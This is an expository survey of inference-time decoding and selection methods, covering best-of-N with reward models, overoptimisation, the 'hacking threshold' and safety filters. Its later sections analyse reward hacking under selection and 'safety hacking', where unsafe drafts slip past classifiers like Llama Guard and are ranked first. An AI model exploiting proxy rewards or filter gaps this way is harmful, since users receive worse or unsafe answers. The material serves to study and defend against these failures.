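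Evaluators now often ask a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, such a judge accepts "championship game" for "title game", which ROUGE does not match. It also rejects answers with a wrong year that ROUGE would credit for their other words. The choice of measure can change which methods look good. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated methods for detecting false answers, using a language model instead of ROUGE to decide which answers were correct. One method's score fell by as much as 45.9 percent. In the paper's human study, the language model's verdicts were closer to people's judgments than ROUGE's were.

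### Rewards from checkable answers

Software can often check answers to mathematics and programming problems directly. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* trains two kinds of controller, called decoding adapters, with a reward of 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it doesn't.

The prompt-level adapter is the contextual bandit described earlier, with one configuration per answer. For each type of task, the researchers selected six arms from 180 combinations of temperature, top-p and two similar controls. They added one arm at a time, choosing the combination that solved the most validation problems the previous arms had failed. This favours arms that complement each other over six similar arms with high averages. During training, the adapter samples an arm from its current probabilities, the model writes its answer, and the checker scores it. The training algorithm then makes successful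 choices more likely for similar prompts, with a bonus that keeps the adapter from settling on one arm too early.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.1 percent of problems at the first attempt with the best fixed configuration and 74.2 percent with the adapter. With eight attempts per problem, the figures were 77.1 and 79.8 percent. These gains of 2 to 3 points are modest, and each figure has a margin of error of just over one point. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the gain was larger, from 14.0 to 19.7 percent at the first attempt.

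The token-level adapter chooses between greedy decoding and temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.25 before each token, based on the model's internal state and the number of tokens left. This raised accuracy on MATH from 72.1 to 82.3 percent. Without that number, the adapter reached 78.0 percent.

Training the controller was difficult because a single reward of 0 or 1 was the only feedback on thousands of choices. The researchers left out problems with very sparse or noisy rewards, and ignored tokens that the model already gave a probability above 95 percent, since temperature hardly matters there. Without these two changes, they could not get training to work reliably.

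An adapter given only each token's entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, reached 72.0 percent, no better than greedy decoding, so the full adapter must have used more than uncertainty. The researchers looked for a simple rule behind its choices and didn't find one. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) reports a clearer pattern in a related system that trains the temperature controller together with the model. The controller used higher temperatures in uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower ones for calculations, facts and final answers.

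As in the summarisation study, the reward is also the reported measure. This matters much less here because correctness is a measured benefit to the user whether or not a controller learned from it, while overlap with a reference is only loosely connected to a benefit.

A checker still leaves out much of what makes a response useful. One of the problems in the paper asks how long a plane takes to reach 12,000 feet if it climbs 100 feet in the first second, 200 in the second, and so on. The answer is 15 seconds. A clear derivation that ends in 15 earns a reward of 1, and so does a lucky guess or several pages of muddled algebra with the right number at the end. A student who wanted to understand the method would value these three responses very differently. An excellent explanation that reaches the wrong answer because of one arithmetic slip earns 0, the same reward as nonsense.

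The results for eight attempts count a problem as solved if any of the eight answers is correct. That is useful to a programmer who can run tests on all eight, but someone without a way to check them has to guess which one to trust. The riskier settings that can help over many attempts may also make each single answer less reliable.

A service seldom has an answer key for its users' questions, so this reward is also mainly useful for training beforehand. What the adapter learns carries over to other tasks to some extent. The prompt-level adapter trained on MATH solved 17.9 percent of the CodeContests problems, compared with 14.0 percent for the best fixed configuration. On the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it reached 71.1 percent with the model's reasoning mode switched on, compared with 65.6 percent in Qwen's technical report, though differences in the test set-up may explain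 part of the gap. All of these tasks have checkable answers, so the experiments don't show which temperature suits tasks without them, such as writing a letter of condolence.

### Learning from the user's own utility

The person who asked for such a letter is the natural judge of it. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies what a system could learn if it observed that judgment directly. In each round, a user sends a query and the system picks the tokens of its answer one by one and cannot take any back. When the answer is complete, the system observes the user's utility plus random noise. The paper measures regret against the best possible answer to each query.

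Without further assumptions, the system can't learn anything useful. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens, with two options for each. For every query, one string of tokens has a utility of 1, a second string that differs only in the last token is worth almost as much, and all others are worth nothing. The valuable pair changes at random with each query, so earlier rounds contain no information about it. The system can only guess, and Shin and colleagues prove that its regret over T rounds is at least on the order of

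T × (1 − 1/2^(L−2)).

With 30-token answers, the system would find something valuable about once in 268 million rounds. If every user asks the same question, the system could in principle learn, but too slowly to be practical, because each complete answer is a separate arm. With 15 options for each of the 30 tokens, there are about 2 × 10^35 possible answers.

The way out is an assumption called "diminishing distance with more commons". Take two unfinished answers y and z of the same length, and add the same token t to both. The assumption requires that

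|u(y + t) − u(z + t)| ≤ |u(y) − u(z)|,

where u is the user's utility. The same addition may bring two answers closer together in value, but never push them further apart. A slightly worse choice early on then can't turn into a disaster later, and the system can build a good answer by choosing the best next token at each step.

Shin and colleagues give an algorithm for each of two settings. In the first, queries can vary, but utility is assumed to be a weighted sum of d numbers that represent the query and the answer. The algorithm combines greedy decoding with LinUCB, a standard bandit method for rewards of this form. It estimates the weights from past rounds and, at each step, picks the token with the highest estimated utility after adding an allowance for uncertainty. Its regret is at most on the order of c × L × √(d T log T), where c comes from a further technical assumption. The second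 setting does not assume a weighted sum but requires the same query in every round. With n possible tokens, the regret bound is on the order of n × L × T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3). Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

The second algorithm can take a long time to learn. It tries every token in the first position many times, keeps the best, and then moves to the next position. To test a token, it ends the answer there and shows it to a user, so the first users would receive one-word answers. With 15 candidate tokens and 30-token answers, the trials the proof prescribes would use every round unless the same question came in about two billion times.

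Real questions can also break the structural assumption. In the plane problem, "1" and "2" are equally useless as answers. Appending "5" to both gives 15, which is correct, and 25, which is wrong, so the gap in utility grows from zero to its maximum. The same problem occurs in ordinary language whenever a later word determines what an earlier "not" negates.

To test the assumption, Shin and colleagues took pairs of texts from two question-and-answer datasets and measured the distance between Llama 3's numerical representations of them. On average, the distance fell as the texts shared more tokens at the end. This supports the assumption only weakly, because the theorems need the inequality to hold for every pair, and a distance between representations is not a user's utility.

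They also tested the first algorithm in a simulation with an artificial utility and no real users. Its regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but its early answers were often ungrammatical, and one recommended "stress-mangling" to a software engineer. Late in the simulation, it sometimes outscored a method that knew the true utility and always took the best next token, in one case by 28.3 to 22.9. One of the paper's theorems implies that the latter method should be nearly unbeatable if the assumptions hold, so the assumptions evidently did not hold exactly even in the simulation.

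The assumption that the system observes utility after every answer may be even harder to meet. Most people read an answer and leave without rating it. If one user in a hundred responds, the 10,000 rounds of the simulation would require a million answers. Responses missing at random would only slow learning, but people may be more likely to respond when they are delighted or annoyed. The theory assumes that noise averages out over time. This kind of error doesn't, so the loss in actual utility could keep growing in proportion to T, as with any biased proxy. An immediate rating also comes before the user has tried the advice or sent the letter.

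## Best-of-N selection with a learned reward model

In best-of-N selection, a service generates N drafts and shows the user the one that a reward model scores highest. Some services remove unsafe drafts first. A service can use this method even when a request has no answer key and the user probably won't rate the result, as with a letter of condolence.

The selector has a proxy score for every candidate, so it doesn't face the bandit feedback problem when choosing among them. But it has no measurement of any candidate's value to the user.

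### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add an output layer that produces a single number. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, using a formula that turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

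The annotators mostly compare ordinary answers because most answers a language model writes are ordinary. The best of 1,000 answers is by definition unusual, so the reward model may have learned little about answers like it.

### The winner's curse

Best-of-N selection tends to pick a candidate that the reward model overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a winner's curse, as in an auction where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's worth. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's score is then about 2.5 too high on average. With 1,000 candidates, it is about 3.2 too high.

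Overestimation alone doesn't make selection harmful. Suppose that quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 across candidates. On average, half of a candidate's lead in score then reflects real quality. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 3.5 above the average, and its quality is about 1.8 above the average. A larger N still improves quality, though by less than it raises the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that true quality keeps rising with the score under this kind of noise.

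For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Selecting from many candidates then picks out answers so long that the pattern no longer holds. The researchers had seen optimised models in other experiments write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

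### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracking this effect with human judges would have required very many ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then selected answers with the proxies and scored the selected answers with the gold model. As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

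They fitted the change in gold score with

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N).

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the model's usual one. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000.

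According to the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If the peak is at ten candidates, the gain reaches zero at about 740, and any larger N is worse than showing the first answer. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so extra data quickly becomes less useful. On their fitted curve, about 10,000 comparisons give half the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm, which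 also flattens early, fitted almost as well in most of their tests. Their theory also implies that the right strength of selection depends on the data used to train the reward model. A service that raises N without collecting more comparisons may therefore be selecting only on the reward model's errors.

Both studies use a reward model's score as the "true" quality. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want. In a real service, quality could therefore peak at a smaller N than these simulations suggest.

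### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues use "true reward" for the value that selection is meant to raise. As selection gets stronger, the expected true reward can eventually start to fall even though the proxy reward keeps rising. They call the point where this fall begins the hacking threshold.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so each score can be replaced by its percentile. The proxy score x of a random answer is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the true reward is

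x − 0.8x⁵.

It rises with the proxy score up to about 0.71, where it is worth 0.57, and then drops to 0.2 for the answers with the very highest scores. The chance that all N candidates score below x is x to the power N, which makes the average of xᵏ for the winner N/(N + k). The expected true reward is therefore

N/(N + 1) − 0.8N/(N + 5).

| Candidates | Average proxy score of the winner | Expected true reward |
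|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.433 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.397 |
| 11 | 0.917 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.228 |

The hacking threshold is three candidates. With eleven candidates, the service does eleven times the work, but the user is no better off than with the first answer. The proxy score improves in every row, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

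Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the expected true reward either moves in one direction as selection strengthens or has exactly one turning point. The theorem applies to selection methods that meet two conditions. First, stronger selection must make the higher of any two proxy scores more likely relative to the lower. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of a score's probability density changes with selection strength must increase with the score. Best-of-N meets both conditions because the density at score x is N × x^(N−1) and the rate is 1/N + ln x.

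The theorem assumes only that the true reward is bounded and non-negative, which is too weak. For example, adding 0.8x²⁰⁰ to the true reward above makes the few top-scoring answers excellent. The expected true reward is then 0.462 with three candidates, 0.385 with 20 and 0.870 with 1,000, so it has two turning points. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the selection strength. For best-of-N, the conclusion still holds if the true reward itself has at most one turning point as the proxy score rises, as in the original example.

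### Softer selection and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-N reduces the risk of picking an overestimated answer by choosing among the candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). This is the temperature formula from token sampling applied to whole answers, with λ as the inverse temperature. If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and λ is 5, their chances of being chosen are 60, 37 and 3 percent. At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

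Because this leaves two settings to tune, N and λ, Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. For each prompt, the software draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more answer than that number, and returns the highest-scoring one. The resulting distribution is very close to the one that gives the highest proxy reward for a given KL divergence. Finding that optimal distribution exactly would take far too much computation for a language model. Best-of-Poisson raises the proxy reward efficiently but does not correct the proxy's errors.

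HedgeTune, their tuning algorithm, finds the hacking threshold for any of these methods. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates how the expected true reward changes with the setting, and solves for the point where the change is zero. In the worked example, the change with N is

1/(N + 1)² − 4/(N + 5)²,

which is zero at N = 3.

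They first tested these methods on 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, even when the reversal affected only the top 5 percent of answers.

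A more realistic test used a larger reward model as the true reward and small proxy models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Where overoptimisation appeared, tuning any of the three methods avoided the decline in true reward. In runs where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting ignored the proxy entirely.

### Where the true reward would come from

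HedgeTune needs samples of the true reward, which Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge is a main limitation, since a service that could measure the true reward would hardly need a proxy. They suggest calibrating once with a language model as judge, or with a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request. HedgeTune would then find the point where the judge's score peaks. If the judge's scores are as biased toward long answers as the reward model's, that point will be past the peak of the true reward, but the calibration will appear to have worked.

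Human ratings are a better source, and calibration needs far fewer of them than training does because it only has to set one number. A service would do better to have people rate answers that strong selection returns than randomly chosen ones. Among 10,000 randomly chosen answers, only about 100 are in the top 1 percent by proxy score, but best-of-100 picks an answer from that top 1 percent 63 percent of the time. The service would also have to collect new ratings whenever it changed the language model or the reward model.

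A service could instead treat several values of N as the arms of a bandit and learn from users' reactions to the answers it shows. This requires no calibration set, but it measures value by clicks or ratings, with all the problems of those proxies.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selector could do with an imperfect reward model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they prove that once N is large enough, best-of-N loses at most about

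C × log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

compared with an ideal way of choosing answers. C is larger when the language model rarely writes the answers that the ideal choice would favour, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. The first term falls as N grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good one. The second rises, because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overestimates.

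Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score, and the reward model is otherwise exact. The average squared error is 0.001, and a user who gets a random answer will almost never notice the problem. But best-of-1,000 selection returns a worthless answer 63 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases no choice of N matches the best possible selector, because N controls both how many good answers the system finds and how much it trusts the scores. Their own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two:

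1. The language model writes N answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The software computes a cutoff such that the scores' excess over it, counting lower scores as zero, averages β across all N answers.
3. It goes through a set of answers in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its excess over the cutoff. In the experiments, it reuses the answers from the first step.
4. It returns the first answer it accepts, or one further answer if it accepts none.

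A high score raises an answer's chance of being selected, but only in proportion, so a few greatly overestimated answers can't dominate the selection. A larger β lowers the cutoff and makes the selection more cautious. Once N is large, adding candidates hardly changes the distribution of answers users see.

All of these methods can be compared on the worked example, using settings at or near the best for each:

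| Method | Setting | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 0.367 |
| Best-of-N | 3 candidates | 0.450 |
| Best-of-N | 100 candidates | 0.228 |
| Soft best-of-N, very many candidates | λ = 4 | 0.429 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 3 | 0.433 |
| Pessimistic selection, very many candidates | β = 0.245 (cutoff 0.3) | 0.463 |

The row for 100 candidates shows the results without tuning. The differences between the tuned methods are small, and another true-reward curve could change their order. The softer methods mainly help a service generate many candidates without lowering quality.

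Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments that used 8,192 candidates per question and the best β they found. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest of four reward models lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The pessimistic method still needs true rewards, because the ideal β depends on the reward model's error, which a service can't calculate without them.

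Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method overly conservative because it limits departures from the usual distribution without identifying which unusual answers the reward model is likely to misjudge. They instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network's predictions tend to be worse on unusual answers, so the selector subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score.

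With a three-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, selection by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 percent accuracy and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and fell only to 81.1 percent. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult and mostly non-mathematical tasks, accuracy with the reward model alone fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. Adding the penalty limited the fall, leaving accuracy at 11.0 percent, but using the penalty without the reward model gave 22.1 percent. The reward model's scores made selection worse on these tasks, and a service without correct answers to check against would have had trouble noticing.

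In one example, the question says that Sarah washes 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and that Raymond washes half as much as Sarah. It asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's loads. Of 1,000 answers, the reward model gave the highest score to a detailed one that got the difference wrong because it calculated Raymond's load as half of David's 100 pounds. The penalty moved this answer down to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because the answer ignored the required format, so the penalty may not have responded to the arithmetic error at all. The penalty could miss a common mistake in the usual format, and it could lower the rank of a good answer that is unusually original.

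### Personalised reward models and Pref-LaMP

A reward model trained on many people's choices can also be wrong for a particular user, so developers have built reward models that adapt to individuals. They usually judge these models by ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the user's preferred text higher. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan et al., 2025) tested whether better ranking leads to better text.

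The Pref-LaMP benchmark consists of abstracts and titles written by researchers. The system writes a title for each abstract, and the benchmark compares it with the researcher's own. In the ranking test, the preferred text is the researcher's title, and the rejected text is the title of a similar paper by someone else. The reward models were trained on data from 485 users and then adapted to 126 new ones.

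Rezk and colleagues considered best-of-N too slow for this use and instead applied the reward models during generation. They added a multiple of the reward to the language model's log-probability for each candidate token and took the token with the highest total. The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. ROUGE-1 measures single-word overlap with the researcher's title, and the last column shows how often each reward model scored its own method's title above one written without guidance.

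| Method | Ranking accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Wins by its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRE, personalised | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| One reward model for everyone | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| The same, averaging rewards over tokens | 84.7% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
| GenARM, designed to score tokens | 83.9% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| No reward model | – | 45.5 | – |
| No reward model, similar examples from the user in the prompt | – | 48.9 | – |

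The first two methods are almost 20 points apart in ranking accuracy but produced titles of almost identical measured quality. The second and third rank almost equally well but differ by seven points in ROUGE-1. GenARM scored its own titles higher than the unguided ones nearly every time, although they were slightly further from what the researchers wrote. Putting examples of the user's earlier work in the prompt worked better than any reward model at this size.

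The ROUGE-1 scores of the first two methods are suspiciously close. These scores, and those of a third method with 67.3 percent accuracy, stay within 0.05 points of one another at all four model sizes tested. The guidance may have been too weak to change many tokens, in which case the tie is weak evidence about what accurate ranking could achieve. The results for the second and third methods are better evidence because their titles clearly differed.

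The pairs may partly explain this. The most accurate reward model had no information about individual users, so it can't have relied on personal style. It could be accurate by favouring the title that fits the abstract, and a seven-billion-parameter model can already write a title that fits.

The ranking test also measures a different task from the one the reward models performed during generation. Most had learned to compare complete titles, but during generation they scored unfinished ones. Rezk and colleagues add that a single badly scored token can spoil the rest of a text, even if the scores are right on average. The size of the scores matters too, because the software adds them to log-probabilities, so doubling every reward can change the text even though the ranking accuracy stays the same.

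Best-of-N avoids these last problems because it compares complete answers and uses only their order. Ranking accuracy can still be misleading, because it counts all pairs equally while selection depends on the highest-ranked answers. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly except that it puts the worst 1 percent above all others. It ranks 98 percent of random pairs correctly, but best-of-100 returns one of those worst answers 63 percent of the time. The noisy reward model in the earlier example, with errors as large as the differences in quality, ranks only 75 percent of pairs correctly, but the answers it selects improve steadily as N grows.

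Comparing output with users' own writing has a major advantage over scoring it with the reward model, because the standard doesn't depend on the score that guided the text. With this comparison, Pref-LaMP showed that GenARM's near-perfect win rate didn't mean its output resembled what users wrote. But a researcher's title is only one of many the researcher might have accepted, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L give low scores to good titles that use different words. The benchmark also reports BERTScore, which compares meaning, and the prompt with the user's examples scored highest on that measure too.

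Both measures give higher scores to text that resembles what the user wrote. This suits users who want what they would have written themselves, but many people ask for help because they want something better. Pref-LaMP could give a low score to a title that a researcher would have preferred to their own, and the only way to find out would be to ask the researcher.

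## Safety filters followed by quality ranking

A service that picks the best of several drafts often also has to keep harmful drafts from the user. A common design does this in two stages. First, a safety classifier, usually a language model trained to recognise harmful text, gives each draft a safety score, and the software discards drafts below a threshold. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are examples of such classifiers. A reward model then ranks the remaining drafts. Both stages rely on proxies, and Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how errors in one proxy can worsen errors in the other.

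In the version studied, constrained best-of-N, the language model writes N drafts, the filter removes those it scores as unsafe, and the user gets the highest-ranked draft that remains. If none remains, the system returns nothing. A real service could then show a standard refusal or hand the conversation to another model, as ChatGPT does with some sensitive conversations.

### Contamination and amplification

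Wachi and colleagues define safety hacking as returning an unsafe answer that passes the filter. This requires the filter to admit some unsafe drafts, which they call contamination. Amplification occurs when the ranking then picks those drafts more often than chance would. If 2 percent of admitted drafts are unsafe, choosing among them at random gives an unsafe answer about 2 percent of the time, however many drafts the model writes. Ranking can raise or lower that rate substantially.

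To see how far, take any reward score t. Let s be the chance that a random draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let u be the same chance for an unsafe draft. Then

(1 − s)^N − (1 − s − u)^N ≤ chance of safety hacking ≤ 1 − (1 − u)^N + (1 − s − u)^N.

The term (1 − s)^N on the left is the chance that none of the N drafts is a safe one scoring above t. Subtracting the chance that no admitted draft scores above t leaves the chance that at least one unsafe draft does and no safe one does, in which case the system must return an unsafe draft. The right side comes from the reverse case, in which a safe draft scores above t and no unsafe one does, so the system must return a safe draft. Each side can use whichever t gives the tightest bound.

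Suppose 1 percent of all drafts are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe draft. Setting t to the highest safe score makes s zero and u 0.01, so the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at least 1 − 0.99^N. This lower bound is 1 percent for one draft, 63 percent for 100 and 99 percent for 500. Suppose instead that, for some score t, 5 percent of all drafts are safe, pass the filter and score above t, while 0.1 percent are unsafe, pass the filter and score above t. With 100 drafts, the right side limits the chance of an unsafe answer to about 10 percent.

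A more accurate filter delays the problem but may not prevent it. If one draft in 1,000 is unsafe but passes the filter, and the reward model always ranks such drafts first, generating 3,000 drafts gives a 95 percent chance of returning an unsafe one. The reward model's error can be tiny, because a draft needs only a slightly higher score than the others to be selected.

Wachi and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in a simulation without a language model. Each draft had a 39 percent chance of being safe and admitted, a 1 percent chance of being unsafe and admitted, and a 60 percent chance of being rejected. Safe drafts had a true value of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The ranking score was the true value plus a random error whose standard deviation was 0.2 for safe drafts and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

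With one draft, 2.3 percent of the returned answers were unsafe. With 8,192 drafts, 99.96 percent were unsafe, and the average true value had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. The filter had not changed, and picking at random among the drafts it admitted kept the unsafe share near its starting level. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe drafts the same small error, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 drafts, because the ranking screened out the unsafe drafts that the filter had admitted.

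### Why one reward model raised the risk and another lowered it

The experiment with real models used 714 test prompts from three safety benchmarks. These benchmarks consist largely of requests that a model shouldn't fulfil, so the rates are much higher than ordinary traffic would produce. Qwen2.5, with seven billion parameters, wrote 256 answers to each prompt, and Llama Guard 3 filtered them. The researchers then ranked the same admitted answers with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork.

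When the system returns an unsafe answer, either no safe draft passed the filter or an unsafe draft outscored every safe one that did. The table gives each case as a share of all the answers the system returned. The shares don't quite add up because of rounding.

| | 1 draft | 256 drafts, Beaver | 256 drafts, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe draft available | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe draft outscored the safe ones | – | 11.7% | 5.3% |
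| Total unsafe | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Writing more drafts makes the model more likely to produce at least one safe answer that passes the filter. Competition from unsafe drafts more than cancelled this benefit with Beaver, but not with Skywork. The filter, drafts and safety labels were identical, so the difference must come from the ranking. Beaver gave its highest scores disproportionately to unsafe drafts, while Skywork favoured safe ones.

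Beaver's training probably explains its behaviour. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank answers for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. When the question is how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer counts as more helpful than a refusal. They trained Beaver, the reward model, on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings, and meant the two to be used together. If Llama Guard replaces the cost model, Beaver will tend to rank any harmful answer that Llama Guard misses above the safe ones, because on such a prompt the harmful answer does what the user asked. Skywork's training data combine many kinds of preference, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists safety among the abilities its models do well on, so a reward model like that can act as a second, unofficial filter.

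The drafts were labelled by a classifier from HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, as a proxy for true safety, and not by hand. "Unsafe" here means that Llama Guard passed an answer and the HarmBench classifier flagged it, so some of these answers may be harmless. Both reward models were tested against the same labels, so a uniform error in the labels can't explain the reversal, but an error linked to something Beaver rewards, such as detail, could explain part of it. The reversal is also consistent with a separate check, in which GPT-5 mini scored answers for safety and usefulness together. Its scores for Beaver's choices fell as the number of drafts grew, although Beaver's own scores kept rising.

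With ShieldGemma as the filter and Beaver as the ranker, the unsafe share rose only from 12.1 to 14.8 percent, and the margins of error overlap. Again, the first kind of failure fell, to 1.0 percent, and the second rose, to 13.8 percent.

### Limiting the influence of the ranking

Wachi and colleagues examine a remedy called constrained pessimistic sampling. It clips the reward scores to a fixed range, then applies Huang and colleagues' pessimistic selection to the drafts that pass the filter. As before, the method picks a draft at random but favours higher scores, and a larger β makes the selection more cautious.

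Let κ be the unsafe share of admitted drafts and R the width of the clipping range. The chance of returning an unsafe answer then differs from κ by at most

√((R/β) × κ × (1 − κ)).

The guarantee doesn't depend on N, so writing more drafts can't push the risk towards certainty. But the guarantee is loose. With κ at 2.5 percent, R at 4 and β at 1, it allows an unsafe share of up to 34 percent, while the share measured in the simulation stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 percent at every N. With β at 0.02, which lets the ranking dominate again, the unsafe share reached 15.2 percent at 8,192 drafts.

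Constrained pessimistic sampling has no information about which admitted drafts are unsafe. It only keeps the rate of unsafe answers near the proportion of unsafe drafts among those the filter admitted, which is a disadvantage when the ranking would have lowered that rate. With Skywork and 256 drafts, it returned unsafe answers 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for plain constrained best-of-N.

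An operator therefore needs to know whether a reward model gives higher scores to safe or unsafe drafts among those the filter admits. The operator can't tell this from the scores or the filter's overall accuracy. As with the hacking threshold, people have to label the highest-scoring drafts, in this case those that the filter admits.

### Putting a safety cost into the score

Instead of a filter, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a single score,

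reward − λ × cost,

where the cost comes from a model trained on judgments of harmfulness. The multiplier λ is the price of harm in units of reward. Dai and colleagues had adjusted such a multiplier while training a language model. Chittepu and colleagues leave the model alone and calibrate λ beforehand, using 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. Raising λ can only lower the average cost, so a simple search finds the smallest value that meets a chosen budget.

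The two designs can disagree about the same drafts. In this invented example, the filter rejects any draft with a cost above zero, and λ is 0.6:

| Draft | Reward | Cost | Passes the filter | Reward − 0.6 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.0 | −2.0 | yes | 3.20 |
| Borderline | 3.0 | −0.1 | yes | 3.06 |
| Harmful | 8.0 | 4.0 | no | 5.60 |

The filter removes the harmful draft, but it treats everything below the threshold as equally safe, so the ranking picks the borderline draft. The combined score ranks the cautious draft above the borderline one. But it has no absolute limit, so the harmful draft's high reward outweighs its penalty and that draft wins overall unless λ is above 1.

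With a three-billion-parameter Llama model and best-of-20 selection, stricter budgets gave these results:

| Budget for average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

The model met the loosest budget without any penalty. Near the limit of what its drafts allow, a small improvement requires a tenfold increase in λ. At that point the reward hardly affects the choice, and selection is effectively best-of-N on the cost model. It is then subject to the winner's curse again, because it tends to favor drafts whose harm the cost model underestimates.

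The budget is also hard to interpret. It isn't a rate of harmful answers, and Chittepu and colleagues set it at −4 for Llama but 0.8 for a Qwen model that started from a higher cost. It also limits only the average cost, which they acknowledge can hide rare but severe failures. If 99 answers cost −4.2 and one costs 10, the average still meets a budget of −4. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) argues that tuning a multiplier makes it hard to keep practically every answer within a limit. Its method instead gives each answer a budget and subtracts each token's safety cost as the model writes. If a learned model supplies those costs, the limit is still only as reliable as that model's estimates.

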